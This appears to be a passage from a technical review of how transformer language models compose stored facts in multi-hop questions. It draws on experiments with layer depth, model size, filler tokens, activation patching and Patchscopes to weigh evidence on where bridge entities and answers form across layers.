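To exceed 90% accuracy, a model needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. This fits their claim that the required depth grows linearly with the number of hops, but they call these experiments preliminary, and three points are weak evidence for a straight line. At the 80% threshold they use elsewhere, four layers are enough for both three and four hops. The two-layer model was too shallow for four hops but still answered 25% of those questions correctly, compared with about 2% from guessing, so it may have memorized parts of some chains.

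The researchers also examined a 12-layer model that had learned four-hop questions in the larger world. They replaced the model's internal state at the last position before the answer with one from a question that differed in one of the entities along the chain, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Changing the first entity had its strongest effect in layer 1, and changing the second had its effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. The later entities mattered at higher layers. Although the model had more layers than it needed, it still worked through the chain in order, from lower layers to higher ones.

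Yao and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name. The model's states at those earlier positions cannot depend on Jennifer, so they have to carry enough information about the chain of relations to work for any name that might follow. The final positions can read only a limited number of bits from those states, and the limit is proportional to the number of layers. For some sets of relations, the number of distinct chains grows so quickly that k hops require at least k/2 bits. The number of layers, L, must then satisfy:

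L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the number of bits used to store each value, d is the model's width, and H is the number of attention heads (the components that copy information between positions) per layer.

The proof covers only the worst case, and other sets of relations may allow shortcuts that need few layers. It also assumes that the positions each head reads from do not depend on the person in the question. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way such dependence would help, but they could not prove the result without the assumption.

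The bound is also far too weak to explain their experimental results. Their 12-layer model has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so with 16-bit values the denominator is about 1.2 million. The formula would not require even a second layer until a question had more than 1.2 million hops. The bound shows that the required depth can in principle grow with the length of the chain, but the evidence that a third or fourth hop needs another layer comes from the experiments.

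### Larger models trained on the same facts

Adding more layers than necessary did little to reduce the training data that Yao and colleagues' models needed. They repeated the small-world experiments with the next two larger versions of GPT-2, which have 24 and 36 layers. The larger of these has about six times as many weights as the original.

| Training questions | 12 layers | 24 layers | 36 layers |
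|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 three-hop | 12.6% | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| 20,000 three-hop | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 40,000 four-hop | 9.2% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| 80,000 four-hop | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Models of all three sizes failed and succeeded at the same amounts of data. The larger models might have needed somewhat less, but the researchers could have missed this because they tried only a few amounts and trained each larger model once. Any reduction was small compared with the fourfold increase in data from three hops to four.

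This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger models needed fewer steps but generalized in the same way. Their experiment with shared weights suggests why extra size did not help with OOD facts. The last four of the model's eight layers reused the weights of the first four, halving the number of separate layer weights. This smaller model slowly learned to answer OOD questions, which the ordinary model had not done even when enlarged.

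### When a model is larger than its data requires

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models pretrained on knowledge graphs can do worse if training continues for too long. The study trained models with between 0.3 million and 1.34 billion weights from scratch on single facts that followed hidden rules. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The study tested each model on 1,000 facts that were left out of training but followed from the others, with ten possible answers for each.

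The only relation named here is "grandfather", so the model has to learn from other families which chain of relations it stands for. A two-hop question names both relations in the chain.

The researchers began with a real graph of 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts from Freebase, a public database. Larger models always fitted the training facts better. After long training, however, the loss on unseen facts fell and then rose as models grew. This U-shaped curve was clear when random numbers replaced the names of entities and relations, but noisier when the facts were written as sentences.

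According to Wang and Tan's team, a larger model could match the best result if training stopped at the right time, so they do not conclude that large models are inherently worse at reasoning. With further training, the larger model might overfit, improving on the training facts while getting worse on new ones. They therefore define the optimal size as the smallest model that comes close to the best achievable loss at any point in training. In their experiments, longer training reduced this size until it settled at a stable value. The best achievable result depended on the data, and larger models could do well after fewer steps. Both findings agree with the fourth prediction.

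To predict the optimal size, they measured the complexity of each graph by imagining a long random walk along its links. The harder it is to predict the next step of the walk, the higher the graph's "search entropy":

H = N × (log λ + Hʳ)

N is the number of entities. The two terms in brackets measure the average uncertainty at each step, first about which entity comes next and then about which relation leads there. In the first term, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records the graph's links.

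Across the synthetic graphs, the optimal size rose by about 124 weights for each additional bit of entropy, so adding 10,000 entities with 10 bits each would raise the optimal size by about 12 million weights. A straight line fitted the synthetic results fairly well (R² = 0.85) and also came close to the optimal size for the Freebase graph.

The result amounts to about 0.008 bits per weight, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Wang and Tan's team point out that the 2-bit figure counts the information in the facts, while the 0.008-bit figure measures the uncertainty of moving between them. The difference therefore doesn't mean that reasoning takes 250 times as much capacity as memory.

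They also found that adding derivable facts to the training data did not reduce the size a model needed. When such facts were scarce, adding more improved accuracy but raised the optimal size. Both effects levelled off as the number of these facts grew. A model may therefore need to be somewhat larger to make full use of data with more derivable facts.

These numbers cannot show whether a particular pretrained model is too large. The researchers caution that the results do not apply directly to pretraining on large text corpora. The U-shaped curve may also depend on how they trained the models. In the synthetic experiments, 10,000 steps meant about 100 passes over a graph of 100,000 facts, far more passes than web text gets in pretraining.

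Weight decay helped the models of Wang and colleagues to grok, but this study did not use it. That could explain why long training was harmful here, although the tasks also differ. In any case, the study gives little reason to expect a pretrained model to compose facts worse just because it is large.

### Size in pretrained models

The best-known claim about size in pretrained models comes from *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023). The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose individual facts it knows. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, this gap was considerable across different language models and did not shrink as the models grew.

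Scores can rise with model size while the gap stays constant. Suppose a small model recalls both facts for 20% of the questions and a large one for 60%, and each fails to combine them in half of those cases. The gap is 50% for both, but the small model scores 10% and the large one 30%. The large model scores higher only because it recalls both facts more often.

In 2024, Yang and Gribovskaya's team tested each hop separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence that a model recalled the bridge entity grew stronger with size, but the evidence that it used the entity for the second hop did not. This is what one would expect from the small-model experiments if larger models stored more facts but still lacked many of them in the layers where the second hop takes place.

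Newer models have reduced the gap. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7% in its best setting, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% even without filler. If better knowledge explained the whole improvement, GPT-4 would have known both facts for at most about a fifth of the questions (9.7 is 21% of 46), which is implausibly low for facts such as atomic numbers and Nobel Prize winners. So at least some of the improvement must come from better composition.

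Like other comparisons between generations, this one can't show whether size was the cause. Press and colleagues' claim is no longer a reason to predict that pretrained models will always have the same gap, but it may still be right that increasing model size alone does little to reduce it.

Results from open models hint that size helps. On the letter questions of Brauer and colleagues, without filler, scores rose with the total number of weights, from Qwen 3 (480 billion) to DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). But these models come from different developers, and the second step of the questions is only spelling. It is also unclear which measure of size matters. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and Kimi K2 about 32 billion, so Kimi K2 is smaller by that measure. Both have about 60 layers, so depth is unlikely to explain the difference in their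 scores.

A proper test of the fourth prediction would compare models of different sizes trained on the same text, using only questions whose individual facts every model can recall. The two sizes of Olmo 3 would be good candidates. If the prediction is right, the larger model should answer more questions correctly, but both should do worst on facts that rarely appear as second hops in the text. The prediction would be wrong if the larger model reliably used second-hop facts that the smaller one could not learn to use, however long it trained.

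### Facts from a table

A model that fails because it has too few layers might be expected to fail on chains of the same length whether it recalls the facts or reads them in the prompt. In a relevant test, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for every hop in a question, listing all the possible entries, such as the physics Nobel Prize winner for each year. The model still had to answer immediately, but it no longer needed to recall any facts.

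When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It therefore has enough layers to follow a chain of four simple lookups, so a shortage of layers alone doesn't explain why it does so much worse with facts stored in its weights.

Depth could still be part of the explanation. To use a table, the model only has to match text exactly and copy what is next to it. Recalling a fact from its weights may take several times as many layers, so the same model could have enough layers for four table lookups but not for recalling three stored facts.

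A table is also available at every layer, but the model can use a stored fact only if one of the remaining layers contains a copy of it.

Repeating the tables may also let the model do fewer lookups in sequence. Suppose the first table links Pushkin to 37 and the second links 37 to Nebraska. When the model reaches the second copy of the Pushkin entry, it has already processed both tables, so it can look up Nebraska and keep the result at that position. It can join the third and fourth tables at the same time and then combine the two results, so four hops would not need four successive lookups. The model can't join stored facts this way because they have no positions in the prompt. Nobody has checked whether Opus 4.5 does this with the tables.

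Putting facts in the prompt does not guarantee that a model can compose them. Most of Allen-Zhu's models, with up to 8 billion weights, could not reliably follow a single link in the prompt.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by supplying the table for one hop of a two-hop question and leaving the model to recall the other fact from memory. If the second-hop table helped much more than the first-hop table, that would suggest that the main obstacle is the storage of second-hop facts. If both helped equally, the difficulty of recalling any fact in a single pass would be a better explanation.

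### What filler tokens can and cannot add

Filler gives a model more positions to compute at but no more layers. Each layer computes its output at a position from the previous layer's outputs at that position and earlier ones, so information never moves down to a lower layer. A result that first appears at layer 40 of one filler token is available to later tokens only from layer 41 onwards. In a 60-layer model, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than 60 layers, however many filler tokens the prompt contains. Chain of thought, unlike filler, gets around this limit.

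Extra positions most obviously help with work that a model can do in parallel. Brauer and colleagues studied this with the logit lens, which shows the token an internal state would produce if it were the final one. When DeepSeek V3 added two looked-up numbers, the first number was easiest to read at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. In correct answers, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

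The researchers also tested chains of equations in which each value depends on the one before. The prompt supplies all the information, so the task requires no recall. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler can therefore greatly improve accuracy on sequential problems too, even though it adds no layers.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3 computed the chain at the answer position, with the early values appearing in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the filler positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that computation over filler looks more like an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. They caution that this is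 a visual comparison on a single task.

Researchers tested whether the model used the information stored at the filler positions by copying it from one question (the source) to another. In a task that adds a given number to one recalled fact, with 100 dots as filler, this moved the source question's answer from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the equation task, the source question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th. The content of the filler positions therefore affects the answer, though it is not the only influence.

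Orderly filler gave similar gains whether it consisted of dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because those positions cannot attend to a question that comes later.

It is less clear why more positions help with a chain of dependent steps. Without filler, the state at the answer position may have to hold the question, the intermediate values and the answer at once, and filler could reduce that load. Alternatively, each position may give the model another chance to complete a lookup that failed elsewhere. Either could explain why filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score.

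Gemini 3 Pro stayed near chance on four-hop questions even with filler, so the cause could still be too few layers or too few four-hop combinations in the training text. A looped model, which runs its layers more than once, could help to tell these apart. If it learned four-hop questions from the same text on which an ordinary model failed even with filler, the ordinary model's fixed sequence of layers would be the more likely cause.

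## Whether pretrained models take the same internal route

The fifth prediction was that a pretrained model would find the bridge entity in its lower layers and use it for the second lookup in its upper layers. In six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights, the bridge entity does become readable in earlier layers than the final answer on two-hop questions. But this doesn't prove that the models use the bridge entity, and there is much less evidence that they do. Pretrained models also seem to reach many answers by other routes, including direct links from subject to answer.

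### The route in the small model

Wang and colleagues traced the route through their 8-layer model after grokking. For the question "Barack, wife, birth year", it has four steps:

1. Layers 1 to 5 look up Barack's wife. By layer 5, the state at the position of "wife" contains Michelle.
2. Meanwhile, the state at the position of "birth year" keeps that relation for later, since the model can't apply it before it has found Michelle.
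3. Layers 6 to 8 combine Michelle with "birth year" and look up the second fact.
4. The final state at the position of "birth year" gives 1964.

They found this route with two tools. The first is the logit lens, which multiplies a state from an earlier layer by the output matrix that normally turns the final state into a score for every token. If Michelle gets the highest score at "wife" in layer 5, that state represents her in a form close to the one the model uses for output.

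The second tool is patching, which copies internal states from one run to another. The researchers record the model's states on the original question, then change one token, such as "wife" to "mother", so that the correct answer changes. They then rerun the original question with one state copied from the run on the changed question. If the model's answer changes, that state affects it. Wang and colleagues did this for 300 training examples at successive stages of training and found that the bridge entity was readable long before it had much effect on the answer.

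### Readable is not the same as used

Ordinary patching shows that a state affects the answer but not what the state represents, so Ye and colleagues checked whether patching produced a specific new answer. For example, they could insert the state for Barack's wife from the birth-year question into a question about the employer of Sasha's teacher. If the model then outputs Michelle's employer, the state must represent Michelle, and the later layers must be able to use it in a different question.

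Swaps of this kind worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation, and only after the model had learned to compose facts. While the model was still memorizing, the swaps almost never worked, even though the logit lens could already decode most bridge entities.

The same gap appeared later in training, when the model could answer unseen ID questions but not yet those with an OOD first hop. Ye and colleagues inserted states into unrelated questions and read them after the remaining layers had processed them. This recovered 99.9% of the bridge entities from ID facts and 98.6% of those from OOD facts, although the model could use only the ID ones to answer unseen questions.

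Accuracy more closely followed how similar the model's states for the same entity were across questions. Early in training, the state for Michelle differed greatly depending on whether the model reached her through "Barack, wife" or "Sasha, mother". States from ID facts converged first, as accuracy on unseen ID questions rose. States from OOD facts converged later, as accuracy rose on questions with an OOD first hop.

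Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing an entity's state with the same entity's state from a different fact. Early in training, the replacement rarely preserved the right answer, but it did so more often as accuracy improved. Consistent states are not enough by themselves, because the model also has to learn the second lookup. In larger models and on three-hop questions, Ye and colleagues found that the states became consistent early, while accuracy rose gradually.

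The strongest evidence that a pretrained model performs the second hop would be that swapping the bridge entity changes the model's answer to the one that fits the new entity.

### The order of the two hops in pretrained models

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this order in pretrained models. It uses 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, it excludes questions that the model can still answer without the subject ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), which leaves 70,000 to 74,000 per model. This filter catches strong shortcuts but is less strict than the search of training text used for SOCRATES.

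The models' states were read with a method called Patchscopes. The model was given a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, and the placeholder's state was replaced with the one to be read. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, he was counted as present in that state. The method can detect entities in early layers that the logit lens misses.

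The table covers questions the models answered correctly. Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. The layer figures are the average first layer at which each became readable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge readable | First layer, bridge | Answer readable | First layer, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
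| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

On average, the bridge entity became readable before the answer in all six models, as predicted, though in the largest model the gap was under 4 of its 80 layers. The bridge became readable between 14% and 34% of the way through the layers, whereas the small model's handover comes at layer 5 of 8, or 63%. These figures measure different things, because an entity can be readable well before the model uses it.

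In a quarter to a half of the correct answers, Patchscopes never found the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine". The method may have missed it, or the model may have answered another way. The method can also give false positives, because the inserted state passes through further layers, where the model could compute the answer during the reading. Biran and colleagues also tried every layer as the insertion point and sampled three continuations each time, counting a success if any of them named the entity.

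When the models knew both facts but failed the two-hop question, the bridge entity was readable almost as often, in 41% to 78% of cases. The answer was readable in only 33% to 65% of cases, compared with 71% to 86% when the models answered correctly. So success and failure differed mainly in the second hop, as in the small models.

Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when they find the bridge entity too late. The averages only partly support this. The bridge entity appeared later on failed questions in four of the six models, by at most 3 layers, and slightly earlier in the other two.

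### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

If the second lookup starts in too late a layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and then continues the forward pass. This lets the model process the bridge entity again with layers it has already passed. In up to 66% of failed cases, at least one such patch produced the correct answer.

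This figure is a best case because it depends on choosing the right layers for each question. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so there are many chances to find one that works. The figure doesn't measure how many failures the method would repair if the layers had to be chosen without knowing the answer.

The result fits Wang and colleagues' storage explanation, in which the second fact is available in the lower layers but not in the upper ones. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the model needed more layers of computation. Back-patching gives the model both access to the lower layers and more computation, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

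It also suggests a difference from the small models. In a similar test, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* took the state a small transformer had computed for a bridge entity and put it in place of the entity's name in a single-fact question. For out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, the model could not answer the question.

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest why. In their standard small model, the layer 5 state for a bridge entity the model had computed had almost no similarity to the layer 1 state for the same entity when its name was in the input (cosine similarity −0.003, where 1 means the same direction). In the looped model they propose as a remedy, the similarity was 0.81.

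States from different layers may be more interchangeable in a pretrained model, because otherwise back-patching could not have worked so often. The repetition task described earlier supports this only weakly, because repeating a name from the prompt is much easier than using an entity the model has computed itself.

### Longer chains in a different order

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers found a neat sequence because they mostly studied two-hop questions. Liu's team applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions of two to four hops. They included only questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it also got right.

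The two-hop results agree with those of Biran and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at the subject's position at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the last token at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, however, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the final answer to four-hop questions did not become readable before the first bridge entity on average, but the model had answered only 42 of these questions correctly.

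Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers of these models recall many related facts at once, at several positions, and that later layers select among them. An answer recalled early can then act as an "intuition-like signal". They conclude that the models don't work through a chain one hop at a time. They corrupted individual states and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They report that early recall influenced the answer more in weaker models and on longer questions.

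However, Llama 3 8B may have answered many of the long questions from direct associations rather than by composing facts, even when it knew each single fact. By their counts, it answered 275 of the 672 four-hop questions whose single facts it knew, or 41%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, was near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, which he designed to avoid shortcuts.

The small models show a similar reversal when they memorize. Zhang and colleagues found that, early in training, the answer became probable before the bridge entity had clearly formed. The reversed order in Llama 3 is therefore good evidence that pretrained models sometimes take another route, but weaker evidence about what they do when they have to compose four facts.

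### A direct link from subject to answer

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* describes how such a route could form even if no training text connects the subject with the answer. The researchers trained small models on single facts plus examples in which a bridge entity is both the input and the answer, such as "Michelle" followed by "Michelle". With these examples, which they call an identity bridge, the models could answer two-hop questions without training on any composed facts. Even a one-layer model could, although it has no second layer for a second lookup.

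This one-layer model gives each input token a row of scores for the possible outputs and adds the rows together. Training on the identity example raises the score for "Michelle" in Michelle's row, and training on the fact about her birth raises the score for 1964. Barack's row also needs a high score for "Michelle", because she is his wife. Training tends to find solutions with few independent patterns, so Barack's row comes to resemble Michelle's, and its score for 1964 rises too. The second relation then shifts the total scores towards answers of the right kind.

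The model has learned a shortcut from separate facts. For the simplest version of the task, the researchers prove that the right answer gets the highest score with identity examples and enough entities, but not without identity examples.

The shortcut works less well when a subject has several relations. A link from Barack to 1964 doesn't distinguish his wife's birth year from his mother's. As the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, two-hop accuracy fell in the one-layer model, in GPT-2 and in small models built like Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy in GPT-2. These settings also brought the state for the first hop closer to the state for the bridge entity, a pattern that looks more like the two-step route.

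In the fine-tuned pretrained models described earlier, the researchers again used prompts such as "the novel was born in the city of" to compare two-hop questions the models got right with those they still got wrong. Fine-tuning had strengthened the link from subject to answer for questions the models got right, but had raised the answer's probability only slightly for the others. A second dataset gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the models' success depends on strengthening this direct link.

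That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which is only a correlation. The shortened prompt may also not rule out the two-step route. A novel has no birthplace, so a model could infer that the prompt means the author, recall who that is and then look up the birthplace. Better recall of the two single facts would then raise the answer's probability without any direct link between the novel and the city. Changing the model's internal state for the author would be a better test, because a direct link should still produce the original city.

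A model can also use both routes for the same question. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku found both a two-step route and a direct shortcut on a question about a city, its state and the state's capital.

### What the upper layers learn from single facts

Besides the linear formula described earlier, Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence that training on single facts leads the upper layers to learn only to pass an answer on. They stopped the last position from attending to the one before it, in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, doing this in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, but doing it in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. The pattern was reversed for two-hop questions, where blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy almost to zero.

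In this small model, the upper layers perform the second lookup for composed questions but contribute little to looking up single facts. The experiment shows this for one architecture and one way of training. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the internal states of a pretrained model.

They extended their work to real facts using Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts from Wikidata. They started from the 100 best-connected people and added their neighbours, which gave 14,995 entities and 16,184 single facts. Although entities averaged only about one fact each, φ could reach 9.6 because so many facts lead to and from the same people. They trained on a natural-language sample with a φ of 7.2.

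On the real facts, looped models built like GPT-2 and Llama scored 79% and 74% on questions with an ID first hop and an OOD second hop, and 66% and 62% when both hops were OOD. The remedy can therefore work outside the symbolic world. But the comparison gives results only for looped models on these facts, so it doesn't show that ordinary models, or models pretrained on general text, fail on them for the same reason.

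Evidence from pretrained models is mixed. OLMo-7B could use the upper-layer copies of its newly taught facts for the second hop, but the edited facts in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* were stored too near the output to be used this way. The upper layers of a pretrained model can evidently learn to look up facts, but not from every kind of training.

### How much of the route is established

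Evidence from pretrained models supports some parts of the small model's route better than others. Some of the best evidence comes from the fine-tuning experiments described earlier.

| Part of the route | Evidence in pretrained models |
|---|---|
| The bridge entity forms in lower layers | Observed in six models, in about half to three-quarters of correct two-hop answers |
| The answer appears in later layers | Observed on two-hop questions; the order can reverse on longer ones |
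| The second hop uses the bridge entity | Observed when researchers inserted a new country and the second hop largely recovered |
| Upper layers hold their own copies of second-hop facts | Observed for newly taught facts in OLMo-7B; inferred for facts from pretraining |
| The second relation waits at its own position until the bridge entity is ready | Inferred from small models |

The last part probably needs to change for English, which often puts the second relation first. A pretrained model then has to carry that relation forward to a later position, whereas in the small model the relation is already at the last position.

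Prediction 5 therefore describes how pretrained models often answer two-hop questions, but it does not hold in general. The evidence about order comes from older open models, while the highest scores belong to models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, whose weights are not public. Researchers could instead test Olmo 3 with the swap used by Ye and colleagues, screening the questions against the model's training text. If inserting the model's internal state for John Lennon into a question about another singer's birthplace made it answer "Liverpool", that would show that the state represents Lennon and that the second hop uses it.
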